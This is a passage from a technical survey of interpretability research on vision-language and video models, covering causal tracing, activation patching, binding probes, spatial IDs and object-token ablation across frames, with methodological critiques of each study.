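In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) patched more kinds of component in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They added Gaussian noise to 500 COCO pictures and asked the models whether each picture contained an object that was in fact there. They then restored the attention output, the feed-forward output or the whole residual stream vector, one layer at a time, for seven groups of tokens, including the object tokens, the object's name in the question and the last token.

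Attention output at the last token strongly affected the answer in the middle layers. The last token's attention to the object and to its name also rose sharply around layer 15. The feed-forward blocks mattered most at the object tokens in early layers, at the object's name in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. This is further evidence that information about the object reaches the last token through the question.

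The residual stream showed a similar shift, from visual tokens in layers 0–10 to the last token in layers 18–31. Some shift is unavoidable, because the noisy and clean runs differ only at the visual tokens at the input, and the answer depends only on the last token after the final layer. The informative part is the shift's location, around layer 14.

These middle-layer effects seem to conflict with the finding that noise highlights only the last layer. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues added noise to the pixels, whereas Palit and colleagues added it to the encoder's output. The encoder can turn a noisy photograph into fairly ordinary vectors, but adding noise after encoding produces vectors the encoder might never output.

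Another limitation of their design is that the correct answer was always "Yes". A component that merely made the model more likely to answer "Yes" would have a high recovery rate, even if it carried no information about the object.

Li and colleagues then used these results to reduce hallucination. Their method, Intermediate Representation Injection, takes the last token's attention and feed-forward outputs, each from the three layers where that component has the highest recovery rates. It weights these outputs by their recovery rates and adds them to the outputs of later layers, which it then rescales to their original length. On the adversarial part of the POPE test, which asks about objects that are absent but would be likely in the scene, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 78.96% to 85.17%.

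| Version of the method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No injection | 78.96 |
| Full method | 85.17 |
| First ten layers only | 78.46 |
| Last ten layers only | 80.42 |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93 |
| Feed-forward outputs only | 85.07 |
| No weighting by recovery rate | 84.42 |

The method needs the middle layers. Weighting by recovery rate adds less than a point, and either component alone gives nearly the full gain. The gain is much smaller in newer models, at 0.6 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 1.0 for InternVL2-8B on POPE.

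### Patching inside the vision encoder

All of these experiments patched vectors after the image had passed through the vision encoder. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) patched individual tokens inside the encoder in *Where To Look?*. They began with CLIP alone, scoring how well a picture matched a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". For each token, they compared how much of the score patching it restored with how much its image patch overlapped the box around the object.

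The correlation was only 0.062 across 100 samples, and between −0.02 and 0.09 in five larger models, including LLaVA-1.5. The team tested those models with blur and diffusion noise. Patching some tokens had large effects, so the low correlation doesn't mean patching did nothing. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important without lying on the object.

This appears to contradict the ablation results, in which LLaVA depended heavily on object tokens. But the overlap measure, intersection over union, exaggerates the mismatch. A patch entirely inside a box the size of twenty patches scores only 0.05. The paper's main example of a mismatch is a token that restored 72% of the score with an overlap of 0.049, and its patch could have been entirely on the object. Other influential tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence of a mismatch.

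Ablation shows that the model needs the object tokens as a group, while this experiment tests whether restoring one token is enough. If the answer depends on sixteen tokens together, restoring any one of them may do little. The CLIP result is also limited as evidence about LLaVA, because CLIP computes its matching score from the class token, which LLaVA discards. The study is preliminary, and a more direct test would restore all the object tokens together and compare the effect with that of restoring an equal number of background tokens.

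### Do text and images use the same components?

An attention head that helps count cups in a picture might also help count the word "cup" in a list. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares text and image versions of five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks are counting, arithmetic, ordering objects in space, recalling facts and judging sentiment.

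For each version of a task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task. A component was an attention head or a single feed-forward neuron at a particular position. There were too many to patch individually, so they estimated each one's effect from gradients. They kept the top-ranked components intact and replaced the rest with values from a prompt with a different answer. The circuit was the smallest set that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer over the other one. On average, it contained 7% of components for text and 15% for images.

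The two circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. Corrected for chance, the overlap was close to zero at the data positions (the picture or the text list), 12% at the question and 38% at the last position.

Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts between the text and image circuits. The parts at the question and at the last position worked well in the other circuit, but the parts that process the data worked no better than random components. The processing of the picture itself therefore seems specific to images, while different heads can do similar work at the question and the answer. Comparing lists of heads would miss this similarity.

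The visual tokens became more like the corresponding text only in later layers, after much of their information had moved to other tokens. The team therefore copied the later versions into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The team tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which could exaggerate the gain. But the same procedure gave smaller gains on text prompts in about 79% of cases, so the search and the extra computation probably don't explain all of the improvement.

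### Objections to causal localisation

Patching may put the model into a state that no real input would produce. The patched run combines one head's response to a cup with other heads' responses to an empty table. Later layers may handle that combination badly, as InternVL's negative scores suggest. Setting an output to zero carries a similar risk. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, warns that doing so always creates an unusual state.

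Realistic pairs of pictures reduce the problem, and control patches can help measure it. If copying a vector from an unrelated picture has the same effect, the original result is weak evidence about the cup. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) used such controls while studying why LLaVA-1.5 agrees with false statements about pictures. Patching corrected about 23% of the errors, and Thube reports that the effects survived the controls. The paper's claims about layers need more caution, because it attributes the effect to cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have.

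Backup components are a problem mainly for tests that remove or disrupt parts of the model. In text models, disabling one head can cause another to take over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that normally contributed 10 points to the answer's score would appear to contribute only 3. They think such a head would usually still be detectable. Removing heads cumulatively, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did, should eventually remove the backups too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and checking the result on new inputs. The work on LLaVA and InternVL combines the two methods, but 50 pairs of pictures is a small sample for ranking a thousand heads.

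Another objection is that tracing may not show researchers where to edit a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a text model, and then edited its weights to change each fact. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

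At layer 6, edits achieved on average 99% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, measures and models. Tracing predicted success somewhat better when the edit, like the tracing experiment, aimed to recover the correct answer from a noisy input. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

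An edit to one layer may override a fact stored in another, so the finding doesn't show that tracing located the facts wrongly. It does mean that an edit's success or failure is weak evidence about where a fact is stored.

Li and colleagues' injection method is closer to the favourable case, because it strengthens information already in the model, and it worked best in the middle layers that tracing identified. However, the team chose the layers from averages over many pictures, whereas Hase and colleagues found no relationship when they compared individual facts. The equivalent test for a VLM would check, for each picture, whether injection works best at the layers with the highest recovery rates.

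## How does a model keep several objects apart in one image?

Suppose a picture shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row, and someone asks a VLM for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. To answer, the model has to link each colour to its place, because a list of the features present isn't enough, as with the red cup and the blue bowl. Researchers call this the binding problem.

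Each square covers several patches, so the model has to treat those patches as one object. It also has to pick out the right square when a question refers to it. Studies of vision encoders mostly address how the encoder groups patches, while studies of whole VLMs address how the model picks out an object.

### Which patches belong together?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patches. Given the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches at the same layer, a probe estimates the probability that both lie on the same object. The team compared several forms, including these two:

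$$P_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w^{T}x + w^{T}y + b) \qquad P_{\text{quadratic}} = \sigma(x^{T}W_1^{T}W_2\,y + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores, so it detects matches poorly. Suppose an encoder marks patches of the red square with +1 and patches of the blue square with −1. Two patches of the same square add up to 2 or −2, and two patches of different squares add up to 0, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. Multiplying the marks gives +1 for patches of the same square and −1 for patches of different squares, which a cut-off at zero separates. The quadratic probe uses such products, as attention does when it multiplies a query by a key.

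In the photographs, 72.6% of the pairs lay on different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be 72.6% accurate. The quadratic probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large and 82.9% on CLIP, the kind of encoder used in LLaVA-1.5. That is about 64% fewer errors than the baseline for DINOv2 and 38% fewer for CLIP. On MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing patches, the probe reached only 76.3%.

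The signal also changes with depth. One test picture showed three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat. DINOv2's early layers grouped patches that looked alike, its middle layers separated the individual objects, and its later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. In CLIP, the probe was most accurate about two-thirds of the way through the encoder. LLaVA takes its vectors from near the end, where some of the information about individual objects may already have faded.

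Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal also weakens with distance. For two patches of the same object that lie $d$ patches apart, the probe's average probability of "same" roughly follows

$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For CLIP, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 patches and $c$ about 0.42, so the part of the probability above 0.42 shrinks to 37% of its size with every 7.6 patches of distance. Singal acknowledges that some decline is unsurprising because nearby patches tend to look alike. The CLIP result comes from one layer and one probe.

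A more serious limitation is that probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3 were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Two white cups should therefore be harder to keep apart than a cup and a bowl. A simple comparison of the patches' similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so general resemblance between the patches doesn't fully explain the confusion.

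It is less clear whether models use the binding signal. Li and colleagues took the component of each DINOv2 vector that their probe relied on, shuffled it among the patches of the image, and retrained a small network to outline objects. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. But the shuffled component may also have included position or category, and the researchers say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance. The signal also correlated only modestly with attention weights, at 0.16 to 0.20 in the middle layers. These experiments tested only the encoder, so they don't show that a language model connected to it would use the signal.

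### Using a place to look up an object

Research on text-only models suggested how a language model might keep objects apart. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports Feng and Steinhardt's finding that such models add a vector, called a binding ID, to the tokens for a thing and its attribute. The vector doesn't depend on what the thing or the attribute is, and editing it makes the model mix up attributes in predictable ways.

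In later work by Prakash and others, the content-free information was the order in which items are mentioned. When a text says that box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, and a question follows about the fruit in box B, the model represents box B as the second box and uses "second" to retrieve the second fruit. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, call this ordering information. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi looked for similar mechanisms in VLMs in 2025, and Assouel and colleagues found one in Qwen2-VL-7B that uses positions in the image.

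Assouel and colleagues gave the model a picture of coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that described all but one of them. They then patched single attention heads at the last token, copying a head's output from a run on a second picture into the run on the original. Suppose the original picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption begins "This is an image with a red square and a". The correct next word is "blue". The second picture swaps the two shapes, so the blue circle is on the left. If a head carries the position of the shape still to be described, patching it should make the model describe the shape on the left of the original picture and answer "red". If the head carries the colour, the answer should stay "blue".

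Heads in layers 18–21 behaved as though they carried an object's location. In another test, the second picture had a different object in the same location, and copying the output of heads in layers 21–27 pushed the answer towards the new object's colour. The model seems to find the missing object's location and then use it to retrieve the object's features.

The team tested the retrieval step more directly by editing the keys of the visual tokens. They calculated the average difference between the keys of objects in two places, then added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. When asked for the colour of a particular shape, the model then gave the other shape's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, provided that they edited layers 21–28. The model was therefore using places to find objects even though the question did not mention place.

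The model first has to locate the objects named in the text. In the early layers, the caption words that described objects held information mainly about the objects' features, and in the middle layers mainly about their location. Editing the values of the visual tokens in layers 5–15 changed the model's answers, which suggests that location information moves from the image to the words in those layers.

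The model made more errors when objects shared colours and shapes. In a 4 × 4 grid, it completed 79% of captions correctly when the objects were distinctive and 59% when they shared features. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average vector from the distinctive pictures in which the missing object was in the same position. Accuracy rose to 70%, closing about half the gap, so a poor representation of position explains part of the problem. The remaining errors may arise when the model retrieves the object's features, since the replacement vector gave it the correct position, but the average vector may also be an imperfect substitute.

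### Does the order come from the vision encoder?

Cui and colleagues asked where information about place comes from. They tested with three squares in a row or column, and repeated the tests with other shapes, pictures of objects and composite photographs. Their main results come from Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

They first patched the whole vector at the last token. The first run uses the picture of a red, a green and a blue square, where the correct answer is "red", the colour of the leftmost square. The second run uses a picture with different colours, where the correct answer is "black", the colour of the rightmost square. Copying the last token's vector from the second run into the first could leave the answer as red, change it to blue (the rightmost colour in the first picture), or change it to black.

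All three answers appeared, at different layers. Up to layer 19 the answer stayed red, because the last token had not yet received the relevant information. In layers 20–22 it became blue, so the copied vector contained the target's location but not its colour. From layer 23 it became black, so the vector contained the colour. The same sequence appeared in all five models, at somewhat different layers.

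To test whether the encoder had already recorded the order, the team trained linear probes to distinguish left, middle and right from the squares' own visual tokens at the projector's output. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures. When applied to the background, they also classified the tokens above and below the left square as "left", and likewise for the other squares, so the predictions formed vertical strips.

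A further experiment tested whether the language model uses the strips. The original picture again has red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second picture has them in the order blue, green, red. The team replaced the tokens for the original's left-hand red square with those for the second picture's right-hand red square. They also replaced the tokens for the original's right-hand blue square with those for the second picture's left-hand blue square. The order of colours in the sequence stayed the same, but the encoder had processed this red square on the right and this blue square on the left. If the language model relies on the encoder's information about location, it should answer "blue" when asked what is to the left of green.

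The answer switched to blue when the team moved the strips along with the squares, either at the input or in any layer up to about 23. Moving only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer. This is good evidence that the language model gets an object's location from the contents of the visual tokens, and that the object's own tokens don't determine that location by themselves.

The two patches differ greatly in size, though. Qwen2-VL-7B turned each picture into 12 × 12 tokens. Each square covered four tokens and each full-height strip was four tokens wide, so the two strips covered 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares covered eight. Moving the background of the strips without the squares would help show how much each part contributes.

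The strips may also be less closely tied to the objects than they appear. Gemma-3's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch before its first layer. A probe could detect the strips at that point, before any patch had received information from another, so those early strips can only be coordinates shared by tokens in the same column. Qwen2-VL's encoder introduces position through attention instead, and its strips formed over the first five to ten layers. Cui and colleagues suggest that strips are a by-product of how each encoder handles position.

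### When the encoder's information is missing

The language model can also represent order without getting it from the encoder. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that had stood alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing.

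In this setting, swapping the squares' tokens alone changed the answer, but only in layers 11–20. By then, the language model had evidently added information about order to the object tokens. It could have derived the order from the tokens' positions in the sequence. In Gemma-3, it may also have taken coordinates from the background, since tokens from an empty picture still carry the encoder's position vectors.

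The team concludes that the encoder is the main source of information about order and the language model is a backup. Pixtral-12B is an exception, because its encoder seems to contribute little. Swapping its strips had an effect only in layers 8–17 of the language model, where the backup mechanism also operated. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, whereas the other four models scored at least 98%. A weak signal from the encoder might explain this, but Pixtral differs from the others in many ways.

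### How order can survive when exact position does not

These results can be reconciled with the earlier finding that linear probes could hardly decode a token's row and column from the last encoder layers of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, because left, middle and right are much easier to distinguish than 24 separate columns. If a token's vector indicated its column only to within three columns either way, a probe for the exact column would be right about one time in seven. But a probe that only had to distinguish squares centred on columns 4, 12 and 20 would always be right, because the three ranges don't overlap.

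The earlier probes also had to work on thousands of varied photographs, while the squares always appeared in the same few places on a plain background. The two studies tested different models too, so the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3 may keep more information about position than CLIP does. If the results differ mostly in precision, the encoder could provide a rough layout, which the language model then refines using the order of the tokens.

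The leftmost of three squares may be in the middle of the picture, so a square's place in the order is not the same as its rough position. To separate the two, Cui and colleagues made one layout with the squares shifted left and another with them shifted right, so that the rightmost square in the first was in the same place as the leftmost square in the second. A probe trained on both layouts learned to tell these two squares apart, so the encoder's vectors contain more than each token's own coordinates.

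However, the probe could do this without a separate code for "first" or "third", by combining the square's position with information about which side of the picture is empty. Probes trained on only one layout reached at most 10% accuracy on the other in Gemma-3 and 60% in Qwen2-VL, so they relied heavily on absolute position. In patching experiments with these layouts, the encoder's tokens shifted the answer partly according to absolute position and partly according to order. The information the language model added itself shifted it almost entirely according to order.

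### Strengthening the signal in photographs

Cui and colleagues then tried to correct mistakes on COCO photographs with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" A model had to answer correctly with the two options in either order, so guessing would give 25%. The team trained position probes on photographs that the model had answered correctly, then added the probes' directions to the visual tokens of the others:

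$$e_t' = e_t + \alpha\, p_i$$

Here $e_t$ is a visual token, $p_i$ is the probe's direction for a place such as "left", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The team applied the edit to every visual token and for every direction, so they did not need to know where the objects were.

The headline result is that this corrected up to 55% of the errors. The figure depends heavily on how the team chose $\alpha$.

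| Choice of strength | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Best strength for each question | 54.5% of errors corrected | 40.2% |
| Best single strength for all questions | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Strength 6, all questions run again | 36.9%, with 6.4% of correct answers lost | 22.6%, with 18.5% lost |
| Random directions, best strength for each question | 13.1% | 9.6% |

The first row is an upper bound, because choosing the best strength for each question requires knowing the correct answer. The third row is closer to practical use. In that row, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma-3's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the edit made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it fixed.

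Random directions had a much smaller effect, so the probe directions matter, but it is harder to say why they help. As written, the formula adds the same vectors to every visual token, which leaves the difference between a token on the left and one on the right unchanged, so "amplifying" the order may be a misleading description. A probe trained on left and right also corrected 33% of the errors about above and below, nearly as many as the 35% corrected by a probe trained on vertical positions. The team takes this as a sign of a shared code for "first" and "second", but it could equally mean that part of the effect does not depend on the particular direction in space.

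### Spatial IDs on the words of the question

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for information about objects' positions in the words of the question instead of the picture. In an experiment they call mirror swapping, a model answers the same question about a photograph and its mirror image, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat. The team copies vectors from the mirrored run into the original one at a chosen layer, for all the visual tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words that name the objects. Their score, the belief shift, works like the mediation fraction and measures the share of the gap between the two unaltered runs that the swap closes. The gap is the difference in how strongly the model favours the answer that is correct for the original photograph.

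Swapping the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers and little effect in later ones, while swapping the text tokens had the opposite pattern. Swapping only the object words mattered in a narrow band of middle layers. In those layers, the word "dog" seems to carry the dog's location in the image as well as the word's meaning.

As a control, the team changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, and the results were mostly noise. This control is weak because changing the colours should barely affect an answer about left and right, so the gap between the two unaltered runs is close to zero, and dividing by it turns small fluctuations into very large values.

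To isolate the information about place, Kang and colleagues put computer-made objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over random backgrounds. They recorded the vector $\phi^{(o)}(i,j)$ at the word for object $o$ when the object was in cell $(i,j)$. The spatial ID for that cell is

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\left[\phi^{(o)}(i,j) - \bar\phi^{(o)}\right]$$

where $\bar\phi^{(o)}$ is the word's average vector over all sixteen cells and $N$ is the number of objects. Suppose the vector for "cup" is (5, 1) when the cup is on the left and (5, 3) when it is on the right. The average is (5, 2), so the differences are (0, −1) and (0, 1). The 5, which stands for the meaning of "cup", has disappeared. Averaging over many objects then removes whatever is peculiar to cups.

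The resulting spatial IDs formed an approximate grid when the team projected them onto horizontal and vertical directions. To test whether models use these IDs, the team took questions about COCO photographs and edited the models' vectors for the object words, subtracting the spatial ID for one side of the picture and adding the ID for the other. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of about 64% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

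The gap is large enough to show that the direction matters, but random vectors also reversed a surprising number of answers. The edits may have been very strong. According to the paper, the added vector is five times as long as the word's own vector, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the edit roughly preserves the length.

When LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-3.2 answered incorrectly in unedited runs, the spatial IDs on the object words were more likely to indicate the wrong position. This suggests that the later layers often used the positions they received, and that many of the errors arose earlier. The team also reports a similar code for time in video models.

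### Do the two accounts conflict?

Cui and colleagues describe the encoder as the main source of spatial information, while Kang and colleagues say models bind places to words and then reason with the words. These accounts are largely compatible because they mostly concern different stages. The language-model mechanism that Cui and colleagues call secondary adds order to the visual tokens. Spatial IDs are held in the text tokens, which have to get their information from the image.

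Kang and colleagues give a simplified derivation that connects the two. They assume that each visual token is the sum of a content part, a position part and a small remainder. When the word "dog" attends to a patch of the dog, it receives a transformed copy of the content and position parts. Averaging over many objects removes the content and leaves a transformed version of the position part. A linear formula with only three dimensions could predict most of the variation in the spatial IDs from the position code, which supports this explanation. In a model like Qwen2-VL, the position part could be the signal that Cui and colleagues found after the encoder.

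Mirror swapping suggests that the visual tokens stop mattering after the middle layers, which seems to conflict with the finding that swapping strips in Qwen2-VL-7B changed the answer until about layer 23 of 28. The difference between the questions probably explains this. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so the model no longer needs the visual tokens once the tokens for "dog" and "cat" hold the objects' positions. "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?" does not name the target, so the last token has to work out the target's position and then get its colour from the visual tokens, as the work by Assouel and colleagues also suggests.

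One could test the combined account directly by removing the order from the encoder's output and checking whether the spatial IDs on the words disappear. If they stayed intact, the language model would have to be building them in some other way.

### Training on images changes how models bind text

Learning to process images may also affect how a language model handles binding in text. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio et al., 2026) distinguishes positional binding, in which a model looks up "the second pair" in a list, from symbolic binding, in which it matches the content of the question, such as "red", wherever it occurs.

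The team trained a small 12-layer transformer on lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by an item assigned to each shape. The model then had to name the item assigned to the red shape. It learned the task perfectly for lists of up to eight objects, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged only 37.2%. Patching showed that the model relied almost entirely on position.

The team then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, and afterwards on a mix of 20% pictures and 80% text. Each training example still contained at most eight objects. The model's accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and patching now showed mainly symbolic binding. Buzeta and colleagues suggest this happened because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so counting along the sequence stops working and the model has to match content instead.

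Pictures also take up many more tokens than short lists, so the gain might have come from practice with longer sequences. To test this, the team trained the text-only model with meaningless tokens between the pairs. Its accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5%, so practice with longer sequences explains only part of the gain.

This is consistent with the finding that VLMs use places to look up objects. In the experiments by Assouel and colleagues, the model first had to match a description such as "red square" to the picture by content, and then used the place it had found. Positional binding in the small transformer refers more narrowly to counting along a list of text.

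The same shift appears in released models, but it is smaller. In text-only tests, the ratio of symbolic to positional binding was 1.82 in Qwen3 and 2.46 in its VLM version. The ratio rose less for Qwen2, from 1.38 to 1.50, and for Qwen2.5, from 1.22 to 1.28. The VLM versions may differ from the text models in more than their exposure to images, so the small transformer is better evidence that images caused the shift.

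## What changes when the input is a sequence of frames?

A Video-LLM is a vision-language model that takes a sequence of video frames. Most open ones keep the encoder, projector and language model, but an object now has a set of visual tokens in every frame, usually at different positions. The model may also need to represent when the object moved and where it went. Ablation, probing and patching can all be used on video, but each needs adjusting before it can support a claim about an object that lasts through several frames.

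### From a clip to 1,152 tokens

A program first selects frames from the clip, usually at equal intervals. If the encoder processes each frame separately, $T$ frames of $H \times W$ pixels, cut into patches of $p \times p$ pixels, give

$$N = T \times \frac{H}{p} \times \frac{W}{p}$$

vectors. Eight frames at LLaVA-1.5's resolution would make 8 × 576 = 4,608, so most models compress them. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of vectors leaves 12 × 12 = 144 tokens per frame. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, use eight frames of 144 tokens, or 1,152 in all. The model lays the frames end to end, each one row by row. Counting from zero, the token in frame $t$, row $r$ and column $c$ is visual token number $144t + 12r + c$.

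Other models divide their tokens differently. LLaVA-Video takes 64 frames and makes 10,816 tokens, according to *Script* (2025). The model in *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024) uses 4 × 4 tokens for each of 50 frames and adds a second version of ten of them at 12 × 24 tokens each, for a total of 800 + 2,880 = 3,680. An object in one of those ten frames enters the language model twice, much as InternVL-3.5 receives a cup in both a tile and the thumbnail. *LLaVA-Video* (2024) avoids this duplication by giving each frame either many tokens or few.

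Some models also merge frames. Qwen2.5-VL turns eight sampled frames into four, as Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Causality Matters*. Each visual token then covers the same patch at two moments, so an experiment on the language model's input can't alter one moment without the other.

### Order, position numbers and timestamps

A frame's pixels rarely reveal its place in the clip. In a language model with a causal mask, the order of the frames supplies this information, because a token in frame 3 can attend to frames 0–2 but not to frames 4–7.

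Position encoding supplies it too. The models that Rahman (2026) studies in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position number. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the attention score depends on

$$(R_m q)^{T}(R_n k) = q^{T} R_{n-m}\, k$$

so it reflects the distance between the two tokens as well as their contents. With a single running count, a patch is 144 positions away from the same patch in the next frame, but only one position away from its right-hand neighbour. Qwen3-VL instead gives each visual token separate numbers for time, height and width.

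A model may also receive timestamps as text before each frame's tokens. Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 accept timestamps, but PerceptionLM, the third family in Rahman's study, has no format for them. In Molmo2, visual tokens can attend to both earlier and later visual tokens, so the attention mask doesn't indicate the order of the frames.

### What the model never receives

Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second clip are about 1.25 seconds apart. A ball that crosses the picture in one second can do so between two frames and appear in neither, and a ball that bounces once every 1.25 seconds will appear to hang in the air. The problem is worse for long videos. The training described in *VideoLLM Knows When to Speak* (2024) sampled between two frames a second and one every three seconds, and discarded everything after the 120th frame, so at two frames a second it kept only the first minute.

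Pooling can lose objects within a frame. If a ball fills one patch, pooling averages that patch's vector with the vectors of three background patches. In LLaVA-Video, each frame starts as 27 × 27 = 729 vectors. The total of 10,816 tokens implies 13 × 13 per frame after pooling, so pooling apparently drops one row and one column at the edge.

Benchmark scores may not reveal such losses. *Matryoshka Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that cutting the visual tokens from 2,880 to 45 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on several video benchmarks. The questions in those benchmarks evidently require little visual detail. A question about a small ball might require much more, and if the ball is missing from the tokens, researchers can't find it by experimenting on the language model.

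### One rolling ball, method by method

Suppose a ball rolls from left to right through the eight frames, covering 2 × 2 tokens and moving one column per frame. In frame 0 it occupies rows 5–6 and columns 2–3, which are tokens 62, 63, 74 and 75. In frame 1 it occupies tokens 207, 208, 219 and 220. The token indices increase by 145 with each frame, 144 for the next frame and one for the next column. The object tokens therefore form a track of 32, just under 3% of the total.

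For token ablation, the researcher needs the object's outline in every frame. Overwriting the four original places in all eight frames would hit only six of the ball's 32 tokens, because the ball moves. Overwriting the ball in one frame leaves 28 tokens that still show it, so an unchanged answer to "What is rolling?" would be weak evidence that the overwritten tokens didn't matter. Testing category therefore requires overwriting the whole track. To test whether a particular moment matters, it is better to overwrite one frame and ask about something that only that frame shows.

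A linear probe can seem to detect motion when it only detects position. If every ball that rolls right starts at the left edge, a probe on frame 0 can predict the direction perfectly. Playing each clip forwards and backwards removes this clue, because both versions contain the same eight frames. If the encoder processes frames separately, the average of its output vectors is the same for both versions, so a probe on that average can't do better than chance.

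Rahman demonstrates a related problem with probes that identify a frame's number in the clip. In an ordinary clip, a frame's original number is the same as its slot in the sequence. On normal input to Qwen3-VL-4B, the probe reached 83% accuracy. After Rahman shuffled the frames, its accuracy was at most 2% for the original number but 80% for the slot. The probe had learned to identify the slot, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model registered the events in the frame.

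Questions need a similar check, because a model can often identify the action in a clip without combining frames. On TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips, showing the whole video instead of one repeated frame raised accuracy by only 5 to 9 points on questions about which action took place, compared with 46 to 52 points on questions about changing attributes, such as colour.

For activation patching, the two clips should differ in only one event. The forward and backward clips are a poor pair for patching single tokens. In frame 0, the ball is in columns 2–3 of one clip and 9–10 of the other, so copying only the ball's tokens from one clip into the other would put two balls in the frame. A better pair shows the ball rolling on in one clip and stopping after frame 4 in the other. Frames 0–4 are then identical, and under a causal mask their vectors are identical in every layer, so only patches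 to frames 5–7 or the text can have an effect. This doesn't hold in Molmo2, where early frames can attend to later ones, or in a model that merges frame 4 with frame 5.

Another option is to shuffle the frames. Rahman did this and then copied in the vectors from the unshuffled run. In Molmo2-4B, shuffling lowered accuracy on TempCompass from 72.8% to 54.5%, and patching the visual tokens at the first layer restored it to exactly 72.8%. That recovery is probably automatic, because the patch rebuilds the original input. Patching only the later half of the layers is more informative. It raised accuracy to 69.3%, so the visual tokens can still influence the answer at that depth.

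Attention knockout gains a new set of connections to block, those between the tokens of different frames.

### Overwriting an object throughout a video

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the object ablation on video in *CIRCUITPROBE*, which first appeared in July 2025. They used STAR, a benchmark of questions about everyday actions, such as which object a person threw. They removed questions that a model could answer from one frame or from common sense, chose frames that clearly showed the object or action, and kept only cases where the model failed once they masked the object. As in the image studies, this selection favours questions that depend on seeing the object.

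A visual token counted as an object token if its patch lay entirely inside the box around the object. The team replaced the chosen tokens with the average visual token from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, one of each trained on images and one on video. The table shows what percentage of initially correct answers to open questions stayed correct after the replacement.

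| Tokens overwritten | Average number | LLaVA-NeXT, image-trained | LLaVA-NeXT, video-trained | OneVision, image-trained | OneVision, video-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 354 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| Object and one-token border | 476 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 33.6 | 52.6 |
| Object and two-token border | 634 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 30.9 | 51.7 |
| Random | 900 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 85.3 | 90.4 |
| Register | 13 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 84.7 | 90.3 |

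Yes/no answers were sturdier, as they were for still images. With the object tokens overwritten, 46% to 79% of them stayed correct.

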